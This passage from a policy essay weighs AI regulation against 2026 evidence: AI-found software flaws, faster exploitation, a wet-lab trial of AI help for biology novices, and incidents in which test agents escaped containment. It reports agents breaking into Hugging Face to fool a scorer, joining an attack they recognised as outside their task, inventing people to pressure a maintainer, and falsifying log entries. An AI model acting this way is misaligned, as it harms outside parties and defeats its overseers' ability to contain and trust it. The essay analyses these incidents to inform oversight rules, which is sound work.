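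VulnCheck's data for the first half of the year look better for defenders. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI, or 1.3%, roughly the same rate as for all vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's rates are several times higher than Google's because each company keeps its own list of confirmed attacks. Garrity concluded that frontier models were, for now, more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

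Those 14 cases support only limited conclusions. CyberScoop points out that none of the big AI bug-hunting programmes ran for the whole six months, since Glasswing started in April and its counterparts at Microsoft and OpenAI in May. More importantly, the 1,061 flaws include only those that somebody found with AI and made public. A criminal who finds a flaw keeps quiet about it, and if defenders discover the attack later, the CVE record has no standard label to show that AI was involved. The zero-day count is a better guide to what attackers find for themselves. It has risen moderately, and some of the increase may be due to better detection.

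The evidence on n-days is more worrying. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) explains that a patch shows an attacker where the flaw was, and tests how much Mythos speeds up attackers. According to The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast*, the model produced exploits for 18 of 21 flaws that Microsoft had already patched. The first took 31 minutes, and exploits cost less than $2,000 in model usage.

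Attackers are getting faster. VulnCheck found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. In one much faster case, an AI agent built by defenders found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was using it within four days of the announcement, and five more were using it by the end of the week. The discovery was meant to protect people, but it also gave attackers a flaw to exploit, and anyone who took more than four days to install the patch was at risk.

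Some machines will never get a patch. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) describes a controller that runs supermarket refrigeration. VulnCheck published 14 flaws in it and recorded the first attempted attack 1 hour and 40 minutes after they appeared in the American vulnerability database. The manufacturer had stopped issuing fixes in March, so owners can only take the device off the public internet and replace it.

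### The autumn flood

The number of CVEs published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November by VulnCheck's count. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) notes that another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. In February, FIRST, an international association of security teams, had forecast about 59,000 for the year but considered 100,000 possible, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026).

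VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase in CVEs to people searching for flaws with AI. A smaller part comes from old flaws, which Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports GitHub and VulnCheck had been adding to the catalogue. Glasswing itself accounts for very little of the total. VulnCheck could trace only 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's, and attackers had exploited two of them.

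Software companies have found many of the new flaws in their own products. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reports that Oracle fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities in its July update, up from 309 a year earlier. Google fixed 433 in one update to its Chrome browser, up from 11 in the equivalent 2025 update, and Google staff had found 401 of the 433. These fixes clearly help defenders, provided that customers install the updates.

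Customers are struggling to keep up, and *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) describes several signs of strain. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch bugs that Mythos had found. In October, critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, set off a worldwide scramble. In mid-November, researchers found a major flaw in Java, which about 90% of the largest American companies use. Around the same time, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency, which press reports linked to hurried patching. If the reports are right, telling companies to patch faster risks causing more outages, because testing a patch prevents such failures but is also the obvious step to skip.

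Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said in early November that he saw signs that the surge in AI-prompted patches had peaked. Five days later Anthropic's deputy head of security, Jason Clinton, predicted a "vulnerability tsunami" within months. The CVE numbers don't show a peak yet. The American database contained about 45,000 entries for 2026 in late July, and CVE.ICU's count in mid-November implies more than 14,000 a month since then, above August's 10,740. Torvalds could still be right, since maintainers see bugs before they reach the catalogue, but he mainly sees the ones in Linux.

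### Restricting models or paying for repairs

Holding back a model is useful only while attackers have nothing similar, and only if defenders fix flaws in the meantime. Anthropic wrote in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos. In AISI's tests that month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already completed one of the simulated network attacks that Mythos had. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 severe flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The head start was therefore very useful to companies such as Google and Oracle, which can assign their own engineers to fix their code, but much less useful to volunteers.

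The CVE figures also suggest a limit on r, the share of the risk that a rule on developers could remove. If 99.5% of the year's published flaws had nothing to do with Anthropic, other tools must already be able to find many of them. The comparison is rough because it counts what Anthropic published, not what criminals would have done with Mythos. Restriction makes more sense for exploit writing, where Mythos had a clearer lead and where the growth in n-day attacks suggests the danger lies.

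Funding maintainers and patching helps whichever model an attacker uses, and is the kind of resilience Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Anthropic already supports an Open Source Security Foundation project that helps maintainers sort bug reports. The earlier externality argument supports compulsion here too, because an AI company can send a project hundreds of unchecked reports at little expense, while the maintainers spend evenings and weekends dealing with them. A rule could require anyone who scans other people's software on a large scale to check the findings before reporting them, or to pay someone else to do it. KIberblick says that its service checks every finding before reporting it, and that maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it has sent them. The sample is tiny and self-reported, and the site has a service to promote, but the result fits the experience at curl.

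Meanwhile, the industry is putting more pressure on software makers by shortening disclosure deadlines. From January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows 30 days instead of 90 for high and critical flaws, and 45 for the rest. Project Zero will cut its own deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Both say that someone else is increasingly likely to find a flaw that one AI model has found, so keeping it secret for three months no longer protects users. That is a good reason to shorten deadlines, but doing so doesn't provide more people to fix the flaws. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026)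 reports that Anthropic has just given maintainers another 30 days on severe bugs that had passed the old deadline.

Public agencies can also help by telling organisations which flaws they can fix later. In June CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, dropped its fixed patching deadlines and told organisations to start with flaws that attackers are already using and with machines reachable from the internet. By either company's count, fewer than 2% of flaws are ever exploited, so this is a much better use of a small team's time than working through 100,000 entries in order of severity.

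The evidence from 2026 does not establish the second premise for software as a whole. Companies with engineers to spare have probably gained more from AI than their attackers have. The premise looks much stronger for organisations that patch slowly and for devices that nobody maintains, because attackers can now easily start work on an exploit from any published fix. This supports a short delay before releasing a model that is much better at writing exploits, tied to repairs that defenders can finish in that time. It does little to support keeping such a model from defenders for long.

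## The Hugging Face intrusion: harm before a model is released

Delaying a model's release gives defenders time to prepare for the people who will use it, but the delay can't prevent harm the model does during testing. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. An experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the intrusion.

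### The test and the break-in

OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark for writing exploits. One was the experimental model, which it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released. To measure their full ability, OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. It relied instead on a sandbox, a closed test environment that was supposed to keep the agents off the internet.

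Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These tasks are 22% of the benchmark, but they made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Agents were more likely to start probing their surroundings the longer OpenAI let them work.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were meant to work alone and not be able to communicate with one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 of them began leaving messages for one another on an internal service. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack. The three researchers, from the AI evaluation group METR and the safety organisation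 Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts.

By 8 July some agents had gained internet access, and on 10 July one found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. The break-in started the next day. The agents had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines less than 13 hours after first running their own commands on one of its servers. They ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories before losing access on 13 July. *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*, in Business Standard, cites people familiar with the incident who said a talented human would have needed a couple of weeks.

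Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to check whether they had got them honestly. OpenAI had never switched on any such check, so the break-in wasn't necessary for cheating. The early explanation, which Fortune (2026) reported in July, was that the agents wanted the answers to the test, and OpenAI's own report also describes agents looking for solutions online.

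The damage was modest, nowhere near the billion-dollar disasters that the bills in Congress address. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials but found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The damage could have been much worse, though, because the agents were able to change private source code at a company whose files developers worldwide download.

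### The missed warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop this, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out. OpenAI's report gives the dates:

- Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages and getting onto the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was misusing the internal service. The people on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
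- On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the service. They rebuilt it with new restrictions and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was safe. OpenAI realised what had happened only on 20 July, after another internal alert led staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. It told Hugging Face that day and the public the next day.

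OpenAI has since cut most of its research systems' connections to the internet and put risky tests in more isolated environments. It has also expanded its monitoring of the models' written reasoning. Staff are now expected to pause the work if they receive a severe alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. OpenAI says the expanded monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but it is easier to catch an incident when you already know what it looked like, and the problem in June was that people saw an alert and carried on.

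### Other tests that reached real targets

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.

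AISI, by contrast, had given its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused.

| Test | Date in 2026 | Who was affected | Time until the tester's public disclosure |
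| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, and a customer at each of two other services | 8 days from the end of the attack |
| Anthropic, with Irregular | From April | Three organisations | Three to four months for the earliest |
| AISI | 25–28 July | Open-source developers whom an agent targeted; no real-world harm found | 7 days from discovery |

Meta also announced in early August that its AI had hacked another company, according to a BBC report cited in *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

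Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected the incidents were a stunt to show off the models. This is hard to believe of the Hugging Face case, because Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion five days before OpenAI did, or of AISI, which has no model to sell.

### Why a review before release would miss this

A government review just before release could not have stopped the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI had no plans to release the main model involved, so it would have had nothing to submit for review. Mythos 5 had already been on the market for weeks when AISI's agents misbehaved.

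Reviewers would also have examined the version that customers get, which has filters and instructions to stay within bounds. OpenAI says these protections can make attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100 times rarer. The released version could therefore pass a review even though the same model is dangerous in the laboratory, where researchers run it without them.

Compulsory review could even add to the problem, because it would mean more testing. To find out what a model can do, testers turn off its safeguards and ask it to carry out attacks, as OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were all doing.

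The incidents are therefore a good argument for rules on development itself, covering how companies contain their models during training and testing, who can stop a run, and when companies must report that something has gone wrong. Such rules also keep C low in the test r × p × H > C, because they slow research somewhat but don't keep a finished model from defenders or anyone else.

### Containment failures and faulty tests

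Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, see the intrusion as a containment failure and object to describing it as AI "going rogue". They argue that the models did what they were told, which was to find complex paths through a computer system, and that OpenAI had not enforced any reliable limits. They add that any organisation can practise containment on its own infrastructure. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, similarly said in WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) that people decided to switch off the safeguards.

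They are right about who was responsible, and better containment would have protected Hugging Face. But OpenAI has more money and expertise than almost any other operator, and it still failed to contain its agents after three warnings. Some of the flaws its agents used were zero-days, so installing every available patch would not have been enough.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, then joined in anyway. The transcripts therefore also don't fit very well with the idea that the agents simply followed instructions. OpenAI attributes the behaviour to training that had rewarded it. When a task didn't work as intended, a model sometimes got credit for succeeding by tampering with systems it was supposed to leave alone. In one of the training runs behind the experimental model, such probing became more common as training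 went on. A better sandbox would contain such a model without changing what it had learned.

Containment is not really an argument against regulation. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves complain that regulators concentrate on the terms of public release and pay too little attention to deployment, where the July failure occurred.

Breaking into computers is already a crime, but the main American and British offences require somebody to have intended the unauthorised access, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended this. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI told Business Standard that it had also been in contact with law enforcement.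 Whoever is held responsible for an agent's acts, a law against deliberate break-ins gives companies little reason to be more careful with their tests.

Anthropic first attributed its own incidents to faulty tests. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the training meant to make a model behave as intended. This explanation has considerable merit, because a model that has been told it is in a simulation and asked to break into something will naturally treat what it finds as part of the exercise. Anthropic's newest model stopped once it identified its target as real.

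But in all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that the company it was attacking was real and carried on. AISI's incident is even harder to blame on a faulty test. Some of its runs had a misconfigured prompt that made the task look impossible by legitimate means, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) included unsanctioned actions. This is not a reliable estimate of how often the model behaves this way, because later agents found and reused what an earlier one had left online.

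In a less reassuring follow-up assessment, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had not warned it of "misalignment of this severity". Its pre-release checks now include a deliberately broken test with no legitimate solution.

### The companies' pauses

The best evidence for leaving this to the companies is that they stopped work without any law requiring them to. OpenAI shut down the experimental model and its derivatives in late July. In August it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). OpenAI later said a significant number of projects involving Astra, its next model, would stay on hold until it had moved them to more secure systems.

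Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Nolan (2026) reported that it then paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause probably did not cover all of that training. According to OODA Loop, it covered the higher-risk training environments, some of which were still waiting for review or better monitoring when most of the training resumed.

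These pauses were a sacrifice for companies in a race, and they show that developers respond to accidents. But they came after outsiders had been hurt. OpenAI did not stop in June and early July, though it had good reasons to, when the agents were damaging only its own systems.

This may not support the third premise, that developers bear too little of the harm, though it appears to. A company that ignores risks to others to save money should still protect itself, and OpenAI failed to do that as well. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't understand the significance of the agents' messages. AISI, a public body with no product to release, also admits that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. Both cases look more like failures to notice how much the models had changed, which a regulator might also have missed, than like cutting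 corners for profit.

### Reporting incidents

The case for compulsory reporting is stronger, because reporting doesn't require officials to understand a model better than its developer does. Shavell preferred regulation to liability partly because some victims never sue, and a victim can't claim compensation from a company it has never connected with the damage. The two organisations that Anthropic was able to reach didn't know that anything had happened to them. Hugging Face knew about its intruder but didn't know who had sent it.

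Reports also help other developers. Anthropic found incidents dating back to April only because it searched for them after OpenAI's announcement in July. If OpenAI had been required to tell other laboratories in late May that its agents were getting onto the internet, Anthropic might have checked two months earlier. A useful rule would therefore cover near misses inside a company as well as break-ins at other organizations.

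Independent investigators also need to be able to examine such incidents. Wijk and colleagues praised OpenAI's openness, and METR took no payment beyond about $400,000 worth of free model usage for the analysis. But OpenAI agreed only to a limited investigation, which did not cover the causes of the behaviour in training, the effectiveness of the safeguards or OpenAI's planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. The researchers say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that they made some drafting decisions with the aim of not discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. An investigator with a legal right of access wouldn't have to worry about that.

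The main danger of a reporting rule is that it rewards companies for not looking for incidents. Anthropic voluntarily read through 141,006 runs and got a week of bad headlines as a result. If every discovery also brought a fine, a less conscientious developer might not search its records at all. The rule should therefore require companies to monitor their tests and keep the logs, and should punish concealment more heavily than the accident. The logs also need some protection from tampering, since agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. The falsifications they found were small experiments, but they couldn't rule out having missed more convincing ones.

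## The wet-lab trial of AI help for biology novices

In the Hugging Face intrusion, AI agents could carry out the whole attack themselves because it took place on computers. A biological attack needs a person who can handle living material in a wet lab, a laboratory for physical experiments. The danger from a chatbot therefore depends on how much it helps that person. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest public trial of such help, and AI helped novices much less than most experts had predicted.

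### The barriers to a biological attack

The fear is that someone who wants to kill many people, but knows little biology, will ask a chatbot how to make a dangerous virus. The chatbot would explain the scientific literature, plan the work and suggest what to change when an experiment failed, as an expert colleague would. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks there may be many malicious but otherwise average people, and that sooner or later one of them would kill millions if AI made it easy.

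Besides knowledge, such a person would need hands-on laboratory skills, such as keeping samples free of contamination or judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which people mostly learn by watching and practising. They would also need equipment and materials, including made-to-order DNA, whose sellers may check the order. Finally, they would have to release the weapon effectively. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway with sarin, a chemical weapon it had made, but a better method of release could have killed hundreds.

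Intent may be the rarest requirement for a biological attack. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Very few people who could make a biological weapon want to, and Amodei worries that AI will enable those who want to but currently can't.

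Help with one barrier achieves little while the others remain. Suppose a plotter has a 50% chance of getting the right knowledge and a 5% chance of then managing the laboratory work. An adviser who supplied perfect knowledge and nothing else would raise the overall chance only from 2.5% to 5%. Written exams can test the quality of a model's advice, but only a wet-lab trial can test whether that advice gets people through the laboratory work.

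### What the trial found

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people from the Boston area with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks.

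Three core tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus in human cells. The virus was low-risk and couldn't replicate by itself. Two supporting tasks involved measuring out tiny volumes of liquid and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. Nobody told the participants how to do the tasks, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

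The AI group could use the best models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before the researchers divided them into groups. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Active Site also published the success rates for each task.

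| Task | With AI | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in keeping cells alive came closest. If AI had no effect, a lead at least this big would turn up about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the lead was 80% to 63%, which is significant. People in the AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. This is the trial's best evidence that AI was useful, though a single positive result among so many comparisons is weaker evidence than it would be alone.

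Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. Anyone who reached the fifth step of a task had also passed the first four, so an early lead tends to persist.

The results surprised the experts. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions from 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median prediction across all 77 was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists, who know this work best, were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%.

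### Why nine successes settle so little

Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the 6.6% rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, to a rate of about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is therefore reasonable evidence against a very large effect, but the trial could easily have missed a modest one.

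To learn more from the data, the researchers later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62 (more than twice as likely). They put the probability that AI helped at all at 85.5%. For completing all three core tasks, the estimate was 1.32, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 8.7%, or about two more people in every hundred.

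Those hundred people would also have a fully stocked laboratory and no reason to hide what they were doing. Participants in the trial didn't have to obtain materials, and Hong and colleagues had simplified some of the tasks. In other ways, the trial was harder than real life, because participants couldn't study at home, ask a friend or carry on after eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst case.

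The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial, and the result suits the industry. Hong and colleagues say the funders were consulted about the design but had no authority over it. The trial was registered in advance and judged blind, which is good protection against bias in the industry's favor.

Few other studies are comparable to this trial. Earlier hands-on studies, including one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, were pilots with ten participants or fewer. Nobody seems to have published a similar trial with 2026 models. After learning the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if somebody repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if somebody repeated it in 2030.

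### Why models do better in exams

The experts' high expectations came partly from written tests. The best known, the Virology Capabilities Test, consists of difficult questions about what has gone wrong in virology experiments. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialties.

Novices with AI do well in such tests too. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight task sets, including the virology test. The novices worked entirely on computers and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Experts had also taken four of the task sets without AI, and novices with AI outscored them on three.

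That multiple makes the novices sound more competent than they were. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so novices with AI still got most answers wrong. But many of the questions required them to select every correct statement from a list, which is difficult even for someone who knows the subject. The comparison with experts is also a little unfair, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while Zhang and colleagues say they gave the novices ample time.

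Even after a generous discount, the effect is still much bigger than the one in the laboratory. One likely reason is that novices can't tell when the model is wrong. Hong and colleagues analyzed the chat transcripts and found that participants got usable step-by-step instructions for keeping cells alive, the task on which AI helped most. For assembling DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, mistakes an expert might have noticed. People with AI placed their first order for materials sooner, but they were no more likely to order the right ones.

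Another reason is that text is a poor way to learn a manual skill. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Participants may also have used the models badly. Although they sent an average of 23 prompts a day, 40% never uploaded a photo of their work for the model to examine. But heavier users did no better at keeping cells alive, which suggests that using AI more would not have been enough. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar problem even in written work, where models working alone often scored higher than novices using them.

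Medicine provides a parallel. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes an Oxford study in which chatbots identified the condition in 95% of test cases when researchers gave them the full description, but in less than 35% when ordinary people described the same kind of case in conversation.

These explanations lead to different forecasts. If the obstacle is hands-on skill, better models may not help novices much until the models can demonstrate a technique or watch someone attempt it. If the obstacle is wrong answers or clumsy use, the gap should shrink as models improve and people get used to them. The protection that errors in DNA assembly provide will probably disappear first, because Hong and colleagues say newer AI systems for biology already make far fewer such mistakes.

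The models in Zhang and colleagues' study had safeguards, but nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information. Scale AI, the company that led the study, suggests that models could answer dangerous questions with plausible falsehoods instead of refusing. This would be a bad idea unless the model could reliably recognise criminals, because it would also sabotage honest researchers without their knowledge.

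### The trained researchers in Anthropic's report

The trial was about novices, but the best-documented recent cases of worrying use involve professionals. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes five cases, which Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, where someone tried to use Claude for research that could support developing biological weapons.

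- In May, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. The application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military institute.
- A researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters kept the researcher on weaker models, which mostly helped with data analysis and study design. Anthropic thought the uplift was limited.
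- Another grant application came from a state-associated laboratory that wanted to work with live orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox.
- The other two cases involved toxins. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, mentions the automated design of toxic venom peptides.

Headlines about attempts to build biological weapons overstate the evidence. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that the people involved were working scientists, and that Anthropic said it could not claim they intended harm. All this research could have a peaceful purpose. For example, knowing which mutations make bird flu more dangerous helps scientists recognise a natural strain that could cause a pandemic.

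Outsiders can't investigate much further because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and techniques. Anthropic also has an interest in appearing both powerful and responsible. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, notes that the company was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn.

Even so, the cases show that the trial is weak evidence about professionals. These scientists already had the hands-on skill and could judge the model's answers, and some had access to specialised laboratories and live viruses. OpenAI, working with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio, has had GPT-5 improve a DNA-cloning procedure over several rounds of laboratory experiments. The one task on which novices with AI did slightly worse than those without it involved the same general kind of work.

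However, a state laboratory with its own experts could probably do much of its research without Claude, so the marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what such people can already do, may be small. No large wet-lab trial has measured this risk. The Western Journal, a partisan outlet, quotes Anthropic's report at length in *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI*. Anthropic said its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user do dangerous research, but wrote of today's models that "we cannot make that same assurance".

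The chikungunya case also gives a reason for caution about r, the share of risk that a rule could remove. The request had come through a reseller that sent whatever Claude refused on to more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access with new identities. One company's restrictions have limited effect in these circumstances, so a rule would have to cover its competitors as well.

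### Acting before there is proof

A rule on AI's biological abilities would have to rest on impressive exam results, a small and uncertain laboratory effect among novices, and almost no public evidence about experts in the laboratory. There is a good case for waiting until the evidence is better. The exams suggested a large effect and the trial didn't find one, so anyone writing a rule from exam scores alone would have overestimated the danger from novices in 2025. Of the 65 forecasters who answered Parry and colleagues again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak and nine raised it.

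Waiting also spares honest biologists from restrictions on a wide range of dual-use questions, like those on Anthropic's newest models. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The honest majority must be far larger among all of a company's users. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that rules based on anticipated harm have a stronger justification.

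In a piece for METR, a senior author on the trial argues that a company that keeps a model on its own servers can easily correct some mistakes, because it can tighten the safeguards if a later trial is worrying. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The argument doesn't work for a model that anyone can download, because nobody can recall it.

The strongest reason not to wait for proof is that it comes too late. The trial took four people more than a year to organise and run. Four new frontier models came out during that time, and Hong and colleagues published the results six months after the trial ended. If regulators may act only on proof, that proof will always be about old models. Good safeguards also take months to develop, so a company that starts when a trial finds a danger will lack them for those months. Trials with expert teams, who may matter more than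 novices, are much harder to run, since there are few experts to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

Parry and colleagues asked survey respondents how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 or does $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 0.7% if a new trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. If such an outbreak cost $1 trillion, the extra 0.4 percentage points would roughly amount to an expected loss of $4 billion a year worldwide. A rule that removed a quarter of the extra risk would be worth about $1 billion a year.

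These numbers are very uncertain, however. Before the forecasters learned the results, the middle half of their estimates of the outbreak's probability ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. At the low end, the expected loss from all such outbreaks is only $50 million a year, with or without AI.

How much evidence a rule needs should depend on how much of a burden it imposes. Test scores alone are enough to justify a duty to test models for biological uplift, publish the results and keep safeguards ready, because that burden is small. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, less than one of the leading biology benchmarks, and most of that is a fixed cost that several companies could share. Making every model refuse dual-use biology requests is a far greater burden because it also affects vaccine researchers. That rule should require evidence of real uplift, unless developers also give verified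 scientists access, as Anthropic does for cybersecurity.

Regulators could decide in advance what evidence would be enough to justify the expensive restrictions. The METR article suggests that a gain of, for example, 15 percentage points in a future trial would make the policy implications clearer. From a baseline of 6.6%, this would nearly quadruple the odds of success, so a trial as big as the first would probably detect it. If the forecasters are right about 2030, novices will still be well short of that level by then, and the restrictions would stay unused. But the same forecasters badly misjudged the first trial, so it would be unwise to skip another one to save $2 million. Experts need a separate trial and threshold, because a result from undergraduates is very weak evidence about a laboratory that already works with live viruses.

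## AI-designed viruses and the screening of DNA orders

Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data. Unlike chatbots, which can help with biology by explaining it, these tools predict or generate proteins or whole genomes. In 2025 a team from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research centre in California, used two of them to write complete virus genomes, and 16 of the genomes produced working viruses.

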